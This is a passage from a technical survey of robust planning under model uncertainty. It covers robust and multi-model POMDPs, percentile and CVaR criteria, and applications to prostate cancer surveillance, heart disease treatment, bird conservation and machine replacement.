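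*Pessimistic Iterative Planning with RNNs for Robust POMDPs* (Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues, 2025), a later version of that work, learns the memory structure instead. The planner starts with one model from the uncertainty set, computes an approximate policy for it and trains a recurrent neural network to imitate that policy. It then builds a controller by grouping the network's internal states into nodes, up to a chosen limit. It calculates the controller's worst-case cost and uses a linear program to find a model on which the controller performs badly. The network trains on that model in the next round, and after 50 rounds the planner returns the best controller it has found.

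The authors tested the method on four problems in which the planner knows only an interval for some probabilities. In the aircraft problem, the probability that the pilot responds is between 0.6 and 0.8, as is the probability that the intruding aircraft changes direction. In the three grid problems, a move takes the agent several steps instead of one with a probability between 0.1 and 0.4. The figures are worst-case expected costs, so lower is better:

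| Problem | States | Lower bound if the agent saw the state | 2021 solver, 3 nodes | 2021 solver, 9 nodes | Pessimistic planning, median of 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 13,552 | 94.24 | 116.03 | 116.58 | 103.91 |
| Avoid | 10,225 | 18.05 | 20.07 | 29.51 | 18.29 |
| Evade | 4,261 | 31.19 | 37.97 | 39.78 | 37.95 |
| Intercept | 4,802 | 16.99 | 31.57 | 101.12 | 47.82 |

On the aircraft problem, the new method removes more than half of the gap between the older solver's result and the lower bound. On Avoid, it comes within about 1.3% of the lower bound, so a better algorithm could improve on it only slightly.

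The older solver did worse with nine nodes than with three, even though a larger controller can implement any policy that a smaller one can. With 16 nodes, the older solver's cost on Evade rose to 147.39, compared with 38.48 for the new method. Galesloot and colleagues suggest that extra memory adds variables to the optimisation, which may get stuck at a poor local solution.

The new method did worst on Intercept, where its median cost was about 50% above that of the three-node solver. The network imitates policies computed as if the agent will see the full state after its next move, so those policies give no value to gathering information. In the heaven-and-hell maze, an agent following such a policy would have no reason to visit the sign.

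On the aircraft and Intercept problems, training against bad models gave better results than training on a fixed model or on random models from the set. On Evade, a planner that ignored model uncertainty did about as well. On Avoid, training on a single model built from the upper ends of the intervals did slightly better, probably because that model happened to be close to the worst case.

The method is not guaranteed to find the best controller, but the worst-case cost it reports for each controller is a valid upper limit. The true worst case may be lower, since the calculation lets the opponent change the probabilities whenever the controller's memory changes. For policies in general, finding the worst model is a hard problem. *On Evaluating Policies for Robust POMDPs* (Krale, Bovy and colleagues, 2025) reduces it to solving an equivalent fully observable MDP. The paper also points out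 that a planner can solve some robust POMDPs optimally while considering only a limited range of opponents, so success on those is weak evidence of success on harder ones. It introduces three benchmarks that cannot be solved in this way.

### How much sensor error a fixed policy can tolerate

A designer with no basis for choosing κ or the ends of an interval can use the reverse calculation of Kraske and colleagues, which finds how large the sensor error can be before a fixed policy's value falls below a chosen minimum. In the maze, following the sign is worth −2.1 at the nominal error rate of 10%. If the minimum is −4.5, the value of guessing, the error rate can be up to 21.8 percentage points above nominal. Halving the search interval five times gives this margin to within about three points.

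A policy's worst-case value can depend on whether the sensor's error rate is fixed or can change with what the agent has already seen. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (2024) cites a proof that, for standard reward objectives, both assumptions give a policy the same worst-case value if the agent sees the state. The two values can differ when the state is hidden.

Kraske and colleagues illustrate this with a rover that measures the size and texture of sand grains before entering a corridor. It can cross if the grains are large and smooth or small and angular, but gets stuck if they are large and angular or small and smooth. Suppose the grains are large and angular, and each measurement is wrong 10% of the time. The rover enters the corridor if exactly one measurement is wrong, which has a probability of 18%. If both are wrong, the rover classifies the grains as small and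 smooth and stays away.

Now suppose each error rate could be up to 20 percentage points higher or lower. If the rates are fixed, both are 30% in the worst case, and the rover enters the corridor 42% of the time. If the texture error can depend on the size reading, the rover enters the corridor about 51% of the time in the worst case. The texture sensor is then wrong 30% of the time after a correct size reading and almost never after an incorrect one, so the two errors hardly ever cancel out.

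Letting the error depend on the history can therefore only reduce the tolerance the method reports, but it makes the calculation easier. For a finite-state controller, the worst error needs to depend only on the current memory node, and computing time grows polynomially with problem size, whereas with fixed error rates it can grow exponentially. A designer can compute the history-dependent tolerance first and move to the fixed-rate calculation only if that tolerance is too small.

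The method works for any finite-state controller, including one written by hand, and for problems with tens of thousands of states. It covers errors in the observation probabilities but not in the transition probabilities, and it assumes that the sensor never produces a reading that is impossible under the nominal model.

As in a constrained POMDP, if the first failure has an undiscounted cost of 1 and nothing else has a cost, the expected cost equals the probability of failure. Over a fixed number of steps, the method can therefore also find the largest sensor error at which a policy still meets a chance constraint. For example, if the probability of entering hell is limited to 15%, the policy of following the sign meets the constraint at error rates up to five percentage points above nominal.

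## Prostate cancer monitoring and bird conservation with rival models

Intervals around probabilities work well when a designer doubts one or two numbers. Sometimes, though, the disagreement is between complete models, each based on different data or a different expert's opinion. Doctors face this problem when they monitor men with low-risk prostate cancer. They test these patients regularly and recommend treatment only if the cancer becomes high-risk. The blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA) does almost no harm but gives weak evidence. A biopsy is much more accurate but painful, and the needles can miss the dangerous tissue.

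Li, Denton and Morgan (2023), in *Optimizing active surveillance for prostate cancer using partially observable Markov decision processes*, used a POMDP to decide when to perform biopsies. The hidden state is whether the cancer is low-risk or high-risk. Four large monitoring programmes, at Johns Hopkins, the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), the University of Toronto and the international PRIAS project, provide four different sets of probabilities:

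| Programme | High-risk cancer missed at diagnosis | Progression per year | Biopsy sensitivity | PSA above 10 if low-risk | PSA above 10 if high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins | 5.8% | 6.9% | 72% | 21% | 24% |
| UCSF | 8.1% | 12.2% | 74% | 36% | 36% |
| Toronto | 7.7% | 10.2% | 79% | 20% | 43% |
| PRIAS | 6.5% | 8.4% | 76% | 33% | 34% |

In Toronto, a high PSA reading is about twice as common when the cancer is high-risk as when it is not. In the other programmes, it is almost equally common in both cases.

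A new clinic does not know which programme its patients resemble. Li and Denton, in *Multi-model Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, give each model a weight of 25% and look for the policy with the lowest weighted average cost. They count half a point for each biopsy and half a point for each year that high-risk cancer goes undetected. The rows below are policies and the columns are the models used to evaluate them:

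| Policy | Johns Hopkins | UCSF | Toronto | PRIAS | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned for Johns Hopkins | 2.74 | 2.54 | 2.65 | 2.59 | 2.63 |
| Planned for UCSF | 2.92 | 2.41 | 2.42 | 2.63 | 2.60 |
| Planned for Toronto | 3.84 | 2.95 | 2.36 | 3.11 | 3.07 |
| Planned for PRIAS | 3.01 | 2.68 | 2.77 | 2.49 | 2.74 |
| Multi-model | 2.87 | 2.49 | 2.40 | 2.54 | 2.58 |

The multi-model policy's cost is 1.7% to 4.8% higher than that of the best policy for the correct programme. With a policy planned for the wrong programme, the cost is 2.4% to 40% higher. The increase is largest when Toronto's policy is used on Johns Hopkins patients, probably because that policy relies on PSA readings, which are much less informative there.

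Most of the multi-model policy's benefit comes from avoiding Toronto's policy. A clinic could instead evaluate the four single-model policies under all four models and choose the one with the lowest average cost. It would pick UCSF's, which has an average cost only 0.8% higher than the multi-model policy's.

### Adding the model to the hidden state

Li and Denton's method treats the identity of the true model as something else the agent can't see. Each hidden state becomes a pair (s, m), where s is the patient's condition and m is the number of the model. The condition changes according to model m, and m never changes. If λₘ is the prior weight of model m, the initial belief in the pair (s, m) is λₘ times the initial probability of s under that model. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives

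b′(s′, m) ∝ Zₘ(o | a, s′) · Σₛ Tₘ(s′ | s, a) b(s, m)

The planner rescales these numbers across all the models, so weight shifts from models that gave the observation a low probability to the others. The result is an ordinary POMDP with more states, eight instead of two in the cancer problem.

Suppose a new patient's first PSA reading is 4 or below, which has a probability of 45% under the Toronto model, 35% under Johns Hopkins, 13% under PRIAS and 8% under UCSF. A planner that started with equal weights on the four models then raises Toronto's weight to 44% and lowers UCSF's to 8%.

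Each model's parameters stay linked. As the Toronto model's weight rises, the planner relies more on PSA readings and raises its estimate of biopsy sensitivity. A rectangular uncertainty set, which allows the probabilities for each state and action to vary independently, would let an opponent combine UCSF's fast progression with Johns Hopkins's less sensitive biopsies, although no programme reported both.

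But a clinic might really have such a combination, and the four-model planner could never identify it. Li and Denton point out that the update still favours whichever model best predicts the results, even if none is correct. That model may still be a poor guide if all four are poor. The planner's probabilities can also become too extreme, because it treats each year's PSA reading as independent of the others, given the state of the cancer. If a man's readings tend to stay high or low for reasons unrelated to cancer, repeated readings provide less evidence than independent ones would.

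Averaging the parameters into a single model is simpler, but it can lose useful information. Li and Denton tested a small problem with two models, two states and six decisions. One action switches the state 90% of the time under the first model and leaves it unchanged 90% of the time under the second. Under the averaged model, the action switches the state 50% of the time. With equal initial probabilities for all four pairs of state and model, the policy planned from the averaged model earned 8.40, the multi-model policy earned 8.95, and an agent that knew the right model earned 9.27.

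The larger state space increases computation time. Li and Denton's exact method took almost two hours to solve even this problem, while a method that samples beliefs found an approximate solution in under two minutes.

### Conflicting forecasts of heart disease

Adding a hidden model number makes a problem partially observable even if the agent sees everything else. In *Multi-model Markov Decision Processes*, Steimle, Kaufman and Denton studied this case for drugs that lower blood pressure and cholesterol. Doctors can measure a patient's condition, but two established risk calculators, from the Framingham Heart Study and the American College of Cardiology, give conflicting estimates of the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

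Denton, in *Optimization of Markov Decision Processes with Model Ambiguity*, reports the health gain from each policy in quality-adjusted life years per 1,000 men, compared with no treatment:

| Policy | Framingham model correct | ACC model correct |
|---|---|---|
| Planned for Framingham | 1,881 | 561.5 |
| Planned for ACC | 1,789 | 695.9 |
| Multi-model | 1,841 | 679.3 |

If the ACC model is correct, planning with the Framingham model loses 19% of the achievable gain, while the multi-model policy loses about 2%. If the Framingham model is correct, planning with the ACC model loses about 5%. As in the cancer study, one single-model policy does nearly as well as the multi-model policy. With equal weights, the ACC policy's average gain is 1.4% lower.

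These policies choose treatment based on the patient's current condition and don't use earlier results to work out which calculator is right. A policy that learned from those results could do better, but finding the best one is PSPACE-hard. Denton also found that when the rival models differ little, planning with average parameters is optimal or nearly optimal.

### A failure bound averaged over models

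Since the multi-model problem is an ordinary POMDP, a designer can add a chance constraint and use a planner such as RAO\*. Li and Denton's objective has no such constraint. If Pₘ is the failure probability under model m, the constraint is

Σₘ λₘ Pₘ(failure) ≤ Δ

Suppose a clinic defines failure as a man having undetected high-risk cancer one year after diagnosis, and sets a bound of 16% on the probability of failure. If doctors perform no further biopsy that year, the programmes' figures give a failure probability of 12.3% for Johns Hopkins, 14.4% for PRIAS, 17.1% for Toronto and 19.3% for UCSF. The average is 15.8%, so waiting a year meets the bound.

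If the clinic's patients resemble those at UCSF, however, about 193 in every 1,000 will have undetected high-risk cancer after a year. Treating more patients does not average out the error, because the same model applies to all of them. The result also depends on the prior. If the clinic gave UCSF a weight of 40% and each of the others 20%, the average would be 16.5% and waiting would no longer be acceptable.

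The failure probability under model m can be as high as Δ/λₘ. With four equally weighted models, a 5% bound on the average risk permits a 20% risk under one model if the other three have no risk. Lowering the bound to 1.25% would prevent this but would also exclude many policies that keep the risk below 5% under every model.

A more precise remedy is to use a separate constraint for each model:

P(failure and the true model is m) ≤ λₘ Δ for every m

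Dividing by λₘ shows that this keeps the failure probability at or below Δ under each model, so it is a robust chance constraint, a bound that must hold throughout the uncertainty set. In the example, the clinic would have to do more than wait. Another biopsy soon after diagnosis would lower the risk to 13.3% under the UCSF model and to less than that under the others. This approach requires one constraint per model, and sometimes no policy satisfies them all. A weaker alternative is to require the bound only for a stated share of the models.

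### Bird experts who disagree

Prior weights are hard to justify when the models come from experts and there is no reason to trust one more than another. In *Multi-Environment POMDPs*, Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2025) use the example of an endangered bird whose population may be low, medium or high. Surveys show only "low" or "high", and conservationists can either do nothing or control the feral cats that hunt the birds.

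One expert thinks a low bird population has a 60% chance of staying low if the agency controls the cats. A second puts this chance at 20%. A third agrees with the first about cats but thinks surveys classify a medium population as low 40% of the time instead of 50%. A multi-environment POMDP contains all three models without weighting them, and the planner looks for the policy with the best worst-case expected reward. An imaginary opponent chooses one model at the start and cannot change it, unlike the opponent in Osogami's maze, who can choose new probabilities at every step.

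To solve this, Bovy and colleagues add the model's number to the hidden state, as Li and Denton do, but let the opponent choose the prior. The problem then becomes a POMDP with the least favourable initial belief. Each plan has a value αₘ under model m, so its value for a prior λ is Σₘ λₘ αₘ. The planner finds the worst prior with a linear program:

minimise v subject to Σₘ λₘ αₘ ≤ v for every plan, with the weights λₘ non-negative and adding up to 1

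For example, suppose controlling cats is worth 2 if the first expert is right and 10 if the second is right, while protecting nests is worth 8 and 4 respectively. An agency that has to choose one plan should protect nests, which guarantees a reward of at least 4. If it controls cats with probability 1/3 and protects nests otherwise, its expected reward is 6 whichever expert is right.

The least favourable prior gives each expert a weight of 50%. Both plans are then worth 6, so a planner using only this prior could choose either one and might guarantee only 2. The dual of the first linear program gives the probabilities for choosing between the plans, which are 1/3 and 2/3.

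A planner using the worst-case rule can also end up ignoring most of the models. In the cancer study, the policy planned for Johns Hopkins has a cost of 2.74 for patients there and less under every other model. No policy has a lower cost for Johns Hopkins patients, so this one has the lowest possible worst-case cost. The opponent puts all the weight on Johns Hopkins, and the planner ignores the other three programmes. If Toronto's model is correct, the policy's cost is 12% higher than necessary.

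Comparing each policy with the best achievable under the same model would avoid this. By that standard, the multi-model policy is the best of the five in the table, because its cost is at most 4.8% above the lowest achievable under each model.

### Solving multi-environment problems

For larger problems, Bovy and colleagues adapted a solver that maintains upper and lower bounds on the value at each belief. Before each round, their version, AB-HSVI, uses the linear program to find the worst prior according to its current lower bound. It then searches from that prior to tighten the bounds, and stops when the gap between them at the worst prior is small enough.

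The tests used randomly generated bird problems with three to five population levels and a one-hour time limit. When the experts disagreed only about what surveys would show, the solver finished five of seven problems. It finished two when they disagreed only about how the population would change, and one when they disagreed about both. Even that one, with three population levels, three actions and three experts, took 34 minutes.

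In their second test, a version of RockSample, the rover knows how many rocks are good but not which ones. Each possible combination is a separate model. These results are for a 3 by 3 grid with one good rock:

| Number of models | Reward if the rover knows the model | Reward if it assumes a wrong model | Guaranteed reward of the robust policy | Solving time compared with solving each model separately |
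|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16.31 to 17.65 | −1.35 to −0.84 | 15.55 | 2 times |
| 3 | 15.88 to 17.60 | −0.88 to −0.41 | 14.17 | 18 times |
| 4 | 17.17 to 18.07 | −1.35 to −0.45 | 14.37 | 65 times |

The robust policy earns 5% to 16% less reward than a rover with full knowledge could earn in the least favourable model. It does far better than a policy that assumes the wrong rock is good, but that policy is a weak baseline because a rover that is certain which rock is good has no reason to inspect any of them. A planner with equal prior weights would also inspect the rocks, but Bovy and colleagues did not test one.

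### More than a hundred thousand models

Even 17 uncertain features with two possible settings each produce 131,072 models. *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for sets of this size. A hidden-model POMDP has the same worst-case objective as a multi-environment POMDP, but the planner looks for a finite-state controller.

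The method starts with a randomised controller and finds the model on which it performs worst. It then adjusts the controller's probabilities in ten small steps, each in the direction that most improves its reward under that model, and searches for the worst model again. An adjustment that helps with one model can hurt with another, so the method keeps the best controller found before time runs out, which may not be the best possible.

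Most actions have the same effect under many of the models, so the planner groups models in which a particular action has the same effect in a particular state. A verification program then searches these groups to find the exact worst case without checking every model separately. With failure probability as the objective, the same search could check whether a fixed controller satisfies a robust chance constraint.

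Galesloot and colleagues compared their method with two existing solvers. One approach solved each model separately and kept the policy with the best worst-case performance. The other combined the models into one POMDP with equal prior weights. Neither approach could handle the full sets, so the researchers ran both on random subsets of ten models. The table gives each policy's worst-case performance over the full set, relative to the new method trained on all the models and averaged over ten subsets. Higher is better.

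| Problem | Models in the full set | Best existing approach, trained on ten | New method, trained on ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles, smaller version | 81 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Network | 140 | 1.07 | 1.02 |
| Avoid | 1,600 | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| Rover | about 6,000 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Obstacles, larger version | about 12,000 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Power management | about 131,000 | 0.64 | 0.91 |

On the three largest sets, training on all the models clearly helped. The last two columns compare the methods more fairly, because both methods used the same ten models. The new method's lead in those columns is small except on power management.

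On Avoid, the new method did better over the full set when trained on only ten models. Each run was limited to an hour, and searching 1,600 models for the worst one may have left less time to improve the controller. On Network, choosing a random model in each round worked almost as well as finding the worst one, but on power management, random choice gave much lower and more erratic results.

### Between the worst and best cases

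Saghafian (2015), in *Ambiguous Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, considers the worst-case rule too cautious and gives some weight to the most favourable model. Let Hₘ(b, a) be the expected value of continuing after action a if model m governs the next step. With a pessimism level θ between 0 and 1, the value is

Vₙ(b) = max over a of { Σₛ b(s) R(s, a) + γ [ θ · minₘ Hₘ(b, a) + (1 − θ) · maxₘ Hₘ(b, a) ] }

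The planner uses only the worst model at θ = 1 and only the best at θ = 0. For values in between, it needs no prior over the models, but the designer has to choose θ.

Saghafian tested the rule on a problem with three states, three actions and three models, using 231 starting beliefs. He measured how much reward the agent lost by not knowing the true model, averaged equally over the three models. The loss was smallest at θ = 0.7, and values from 0.6 to 0.9 all did better than either extreme. This is some evidence against full pessimism, but averaging over equally likely models favours less cautious rules. Li and Denton's planner with equal weights maximises average reward directly, so it would be a stronger competitor than the two extremes.

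The rule also chooses the worst and best models again at every step, and the agent never learns which model is right. Li and Denton object that choosing again each time can make the assumed model inconsistent over time. For a patient, the planner might assume slow progression one year and fast progression the next, even though each programme's model has a constant rate.

Mixing best and worst cases also makes the problem harder to solve, because the value function may no longer be convex in the belief. Saghafian proved that the function remains convex if the worst model does not depend on the belief. This happens, for instance, when one model's observations are a noisier version of those under every other model.

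He also proved an upper limit on the reward lost if the models are similar enough, but the limit is very loose. For example, with three states, three observations and a discount factor of 0.9, if the probabilities of each next state and observation differ by at most 0.01 between models, the limit over a long run is about 510 times the largest single-step reward. If rewards are never negative, the agent could not lose more than 10 times that reward anyway. The limit becomes informative only when the probabilities agree to within about 0.0002.

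A failure bound should not use the same weighted average of the worst and best models. If a policy fails 10% of the time under the worst model and never under the best, giving the worst model a weight of θ = 0.7 produces a risk of 7%. The policy would then meet an 8% bound, even though it would break that bound if the worst model is correct.

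## Machine replacement with a guarantee over most models

Saghafian's rule is less cautious than planning for the worst case alone because it also gives some weight to the best case. A planner can also be less cautious by ignoring a small share of the possible models and guaranteeing the agent's performance under all the others. Delage and Mannor (2010) developed this approach for agents that see their state in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*. One of their examples is a factory owner who has to decide when to repair an ageing machine.

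*Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) describes a ten-state version. Eight states are stages of wear, and the other two are a normal repair and a long repair. The owner earns 20 per period in the first seven stages, nothing in the eighth, 18 during a normal repair and 10 during a long one. The discount factor is 0.8. Because a normal repair loses little income compared with a worn-out machine, the best time to repair depends on how fast the machine wears, which the owner has to estimate. When the true transition probabilities differed even slightly from the estimates, the policy planned from those estimates did noticeably worse.

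Delage and Mannor start from a posterior, which is a probability distribution over models after taking the data into account. Their percentile criterion looks for the policy π and the highest reward level y that satisfy

maximise y subject to P(V^π(M) ≥ y) ≥ 1 − ε

The probability is over models M drawn from the posterior, and V^π(M) is the policy's expected reward if M is correct. This is a chance constraint on the model. With ε = 0.05, the policy's expected reward is at least y under models that together have 95% of the posterior probability.

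The guarantee covers the average reward under each model. It protects against errors in the model but does not limit how bad a single run can be. It is therefore better suited to a factory with hundreds of identical machines, where good and bad runs largely average out, than to a single spacecraft.

### Ten equally likely models

Suppose a planner considers ten models equally likely. Policy A earns 10 under nine of them and −20 under the tenth, while policy B earns 6 under all ten.

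| Rule | Policy A | Policy B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over models | 7 | 6 | A |
| 90% percentile | 10 | 6 | A |
| Worst case | −20 | 6 | B |

The 90% percentile for policy A is also its worst case over the nine models where it does well. In general, the percentile value equals the best worst-case value a planner can obtain by choosing both a policy and a set of models with total probability at least 1 − ε.

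The proof has two steps. If a policy earns at least y under every model in a set with total probability at least 1 − ε, it earns at least y with probability at least 1 − ε, so no such set can give a higher value than the percentile criterion. Conversely, the models under which the best policy for the percentile criterion reaches its guaranteed level have a total probability of at least 1 − ε, and the policy's worst case over them is at least that level.

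However, the right set of models depends on the policy. In the example, a planner that picked nine of the ten models before comparing the policies would have ten possible sets. Only the set without the tenth model leads to policy A and a guarantee of 10. With any other set, policy A has a worst case of −20, so the planner selects policy B, whose guarantee of 6 is valid but lower than necessary.

### Uncertain repair bills

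The percentile problem is much easier if only the rewards are uncertain and the planner's uncertainty about them is Gaussian. Let x(s, a) be the expected number of times a policy takes action a in state s, with later times discounted. The policy's expected total reward is then the sum of r(s, a) x(s, a), which is also Gaussian. If the rewards have mean vector μ and covariance matrix C, the highest level the policy can guarantee is

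y = μᵀx − z √(xᵀCx)

where z is the number of standard deviations that matches the required confidence, such as 1.645 for 95%. As Ruan, Chen and Ho (2023), in *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity*, explain, maximising this over x is a second-order cone program, a type of convex problem that commercial solvers handle efficiently.

Suppose the owner of a large factory must replace or overhaul every machine in alternate years, starting next year. Either treatment restores a machine to new condition. Replacement costs an estimated $10,000 on average, and the uncertainty about that average has a standard deviation of $1,000. An overhaul costs an estimated $8,000 on average, but few have been done, so the standard deviation is $4,000. The errors in the two estimates are independent. With a discount factor of 0.8 per year, each machine needs the equivalent of 0.8 + 0.8³ + 0.8⁵ + … = 2.22 treatments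 today.

The worst-case planner in the table below uses a rectangular set that contains both true costs with at least 95% probability. To achieve this, the set extends to 1.96 standard deviations above each cost's estimate.

| Planner | Policy | Expected cost per machine | Cost not exceeded under 95% of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Overhaul every machine | 17.8 | 32.4 |
| Worst case | Replace every machine | 22.2 | 25.9 |
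| 95% percentile | Replace 87%, overhaul 13% | 21.6 | 25.3 |

The percentile policy costs less on average than the worst-case policy and has a better guarantee. Overhauling a few machines spreads the uncertainty over two prices, and the estimates of both are unlikely to be far too low at once. Worst-case planning ignores this benefit because it allows both prices to be high together. Its guarantee would be 26.6, although the cost of its policy stays within 25.9 under 95% of models.

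The percentile policy depends on the required confidence. Below about 69%, it would overhaul every machine, like the nominal policy.

*Distributionally Robust Counterpart in Markov Decision Processes* (2015) compares several policies on a similar machine replacement problem with Gaussian rewards. Over 10,000 trials, the nominal policy had the highest average reward. A policy planned for the least favourable of a set of reward distributions balanced a high average and a low variance better than either the nominal policy or an ordinary worst-case policy.

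### Uncertain rates of wear

Delage and Mannor proved that the percentile problem is NP-hard for general uncertainty about either the rewards or the transition probabilities. Part of the difficulty is choosing which models to leave out. With 100 equally likely models and ε = 0.1, there are about 17 trillion ways to leave out ten.

For uncertain transitions, they developed an approximation that uses Dirichlet distributions. A Dirichlet distribution over the next state has one parameter for each possible state, and the planner updates each parameter by adding the number of times that transition has occurred. The planner then estimates each policy's average reward over the posterior and selects the policy with the highest estimate.

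Planning with the average transition probabilities would not give the same result. Suppose a machine survives each year with probability 0.7 or 0.9, each equally likely. At a discount factor of 0.8, its expected discounted working life is 2.27 years in the first case and 3.57 in the second, for an average of 2.92. Using the average survival probability of 0.8 gives only 2.78. Delage and Mannor correct for most of this difference with a term calculated from the posterior's covariance.

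The method maximises a quantity that does not contain ε. This works because the posterior narrows as data accumulate, which brings a policy's percentile close to its average. The loss compared with the best percentile policy is at most of order 1/√(εN), where N is the number of observations for the least-observed combination of state and action. Lowering ε from 10% to 1% therefore requires ten times as much data for the same bound. If the factory has never repaired a machine at the third stage of wear, N is zero and the bound gives no guarantee.

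With a Dirichlet posterior, every transition matrix remains possible however much data the planner has, as the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out. Planning for the worst case is therefore no use unless the planner restricts the set of matrices. Otherwise, the owner would have to assume that a new machine could fail immediately every time, even after thousands of machines had lasted for years.

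Another approach replaces the posterior with a finite list of models. *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Meraklı and Küçükyavuz, 2019) applies it to managing relief supplies in slow-onset disasters such as famine, drought or war. At the start of each period, an aid agency decides how much food or medicine to order. It pays for storage, shortages and the disposal of expired goods. Demand depends on political and natural events, and supply depends largely on voluntary donations, so the agency cannot estimate either reliably.

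Their planner looks for the smallest budget y that covers the expected total cost under models with a combined probability of at least 1 − ε. If model k has probability pₖ, the constraints are

cost under model k ≤ y + B·zₖ for every k, and Σₖ pₖ zₖ ≤ ε

Each zₖ is 0 or 1, and B is large enough to make the first constraint irrelevant when zₖ = 1. The solver therefore selects the policy and the models to leave out together. At ε = 0 it can leave none out, and the problem becomes ordinary worst-case planning over the list.

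Unlike Delage and Mannor's methods, this approach allows costs and transition probabilities to both be uncertain and to be related in any way. For example, a drought can raise demand, reduce donations and push up prices. The agency chooses one policy at the start and keeps it whichever model is correct. Meraklı and Küçükyavuz consider the percentile suitable here because the agency manages many kinds of supplies, so chance variations in their costs tend to cancel out.

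Finding the best deterministic policy for several models is NP-hard even when the objective is average reward rather than a percentile. Steimle (2021), in *Decomposition methods for solving Markov decision processes with multiple models*, notes that the integer programs used to find exact solutions had so far handled only small problems.

### Choosing the shape of the set

A common way to avoid the NP-hard problem is to choose a credible region, a set that contains the true model with a stated posterior probability, and plan for the worst model in it. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (Behzadian, Russel and colleagues, 2021) proves that if the region has a probability of at least 1 − ε, the worst-case value is a valid percentile guarantee. The region can have any shape, but the worst-case problem is easy to solve only for certain shapes, such as rectangular sets.

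An example with a single uncertain step illustrates how much the shape matters. The agent moves to one of three states and earns 0.25, 0.25 or −1. The posterior is a Dirichlet distribution with parameters 10, 10 and 1, which gives average probabilities of about 0.48, 0.48 and 0.05. The required confidence is 80%.

The first two states give the same reward, so the expected reward, 0.25 − 1.25p, depends only on the probability p of reaching the third. Under this posterior, p is at most 0.077 with probability 80%. A region that limits p to 0.077 and allows any split between the other two states therefore guarantees an expected reward of 0.153, which is the exact percentile value.

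A region that treats all three directions alike also limits errors in the split between the first two states, even though those errors don't affect the reward. With this extra limit, the region must allow a much larger p to contain 80% of the probability. Behzadian and colleagues report a guarantee of only −0.06 for such a region and 0.16 for one that restricts p more tightly. The second figure is slightly above the exact value of 0.153, which no valid region can exceed. The difference may arise because they used posterior samples.

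For longer problems, their algorithm first solves the nominal model to estimate the value of each next state. It then finds the smallest evenly shaped region with enough probability and reshapes it to reduce its span, the difference between the highest and lowest expected values that models in the region can give. Finally, it resizes the region so that it again has enough probability. The nominal values may not lead to the best shape, but the resizing keeps the guarantee valid.

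They also prove that the percentile value exceeds the worst-case value by at most the largest span for any state and action, divided by 1 − γ. For a machine with a discount factor of 0.8, this bound is five times the largest span. A large region therefore doesn't make the planner too cautious if it is large only in directions that hardly change the expected value.

Lobo, Zick and colleagues (2023), in *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, dispense with the region. At each step of the backward calculation, their planner draws possible transition probabilities from the posterior, calculates the expected value under each, and takes the percentile of those values directly:

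V(s) = max over a of the (1 − ε) percentile of Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ]

On the same three-state example, the reported values are 0.17 for this method and 0.025 for an evenly shaped region. The 0.17 is again above the exact value of 0.153.

The advantage grows with the number of possible next states. If the posterior is roughly Gaussian, a region shaped to fit it must extend 4.1 standard deviations in every direction to hold 95% of the probability when there are ten next states, and 11.1 when there are a hundred. Taking the percentile of the expected value directly requires only 1.645 standard deviations in either case. Lobo and colleagues found that their method produced less cautious policies in three test domains.

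It still leaves some excess caution because it takes a separate percentile for each state and action. Suppose a policy's reward depends equally on 20 independent probabilities, and an error of one standard deviation in any of them changes the reward by one point. The errors partly cancel, so the reward that the policy exceeds with 95% probability is 7.4 points below the average. A rectangular set that contains all 20 probabilities with 95% probability must allow each to be about 2.8 standard deviations too low, so its worst case is 56 points below the average.

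### Losses outside the guarantee

Now suppose policy A earns −2,000 instead of −20 under the tenth model. Its average reward falls from 7 to −191, so a planner that maximises the average rejects it. Its 90% percentile is still 10, so the percentile planner still chooses it. The criterion limits the probability of falling below the guaranteed level, but not the size of the shortfall.

The choice can also depend on a difference in the prior so small that few planners could defend it. If the planner gave the tenth model a weight of 10.1% instead of 10%, policy A's percentile would drop from 10 to −2,000.

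Some researchers therefore prefer CVaR across models, the average reward over the worst fraction α of them. When α is at least 10%, policy A's CVaR is 10 − 3/α in the original example and 10 − 201/α in the altered one. Policy A beats policy B's 6 in the original when α is above 75%, but policy B is better at every level in the altered version. Like the CVaR of outcomes in Osogami's work, this measure corresponds to a worst case, but here the opponent changes the weights of the models.

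CVaR is also easier to optimise. According to the survey, Chen and Bowling proved that objectives combining many percentiles can be approximately optimised in polynomial time for a fixed number of steps if the weights never increase from worse results to better ones. CVaR meets this condition because it weights all the results in the worst fraction equally and ignores the rest. The percentile criterion does not, because it puts all its weight on one point and none on anything worse.

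*Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) applies CVaR to a machine with four stages of wear. Doing nothing has a low average cost, but the tail of the cost distribution grows longer as the machine ages. The paper draws 2,000 possible reward functions and compares the policy with the best average reward to policies that also give weight to CVaR. The policies that included CVaR had much smaller tails.

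It is reasonable to prefer the percentile when data are scarce, because CVaR depends on rare extreme values that are hard to estimate. Ruan and colleagues tested this with two actions whose rewards had the same heavy-tailed distribution, except that one was shifted slightly higher. Given 1,000 samples of each, the planner identified the better action more reliably with the percentile than with CVaR, and the difference grew as the tails became heavier. In the altered ten-model example, however, the loss of 2,000 is known, so difficulty in estimating it is no reason to ignore it.

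With Gaussian uncertainty, the choice between the two measures matters little. The average of the worst 5% of results is about 2.06 standard deviations below the mean, which is also the value that results exceed with 98% probability, so a planner can get the same policy from either measure by changing the confidence level. The measures lead to different policies when some policies have rare, very large losses that others avoid.

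As a compromise, Ruan and colleagues maximise a weighted average of the mean and the percentile. In the altered ten-model example, policy B becomes the better choice when the mean has a weight of just over 2%. In the original example, policy A is better at any weight, because both its mean and its percentile are above 6.

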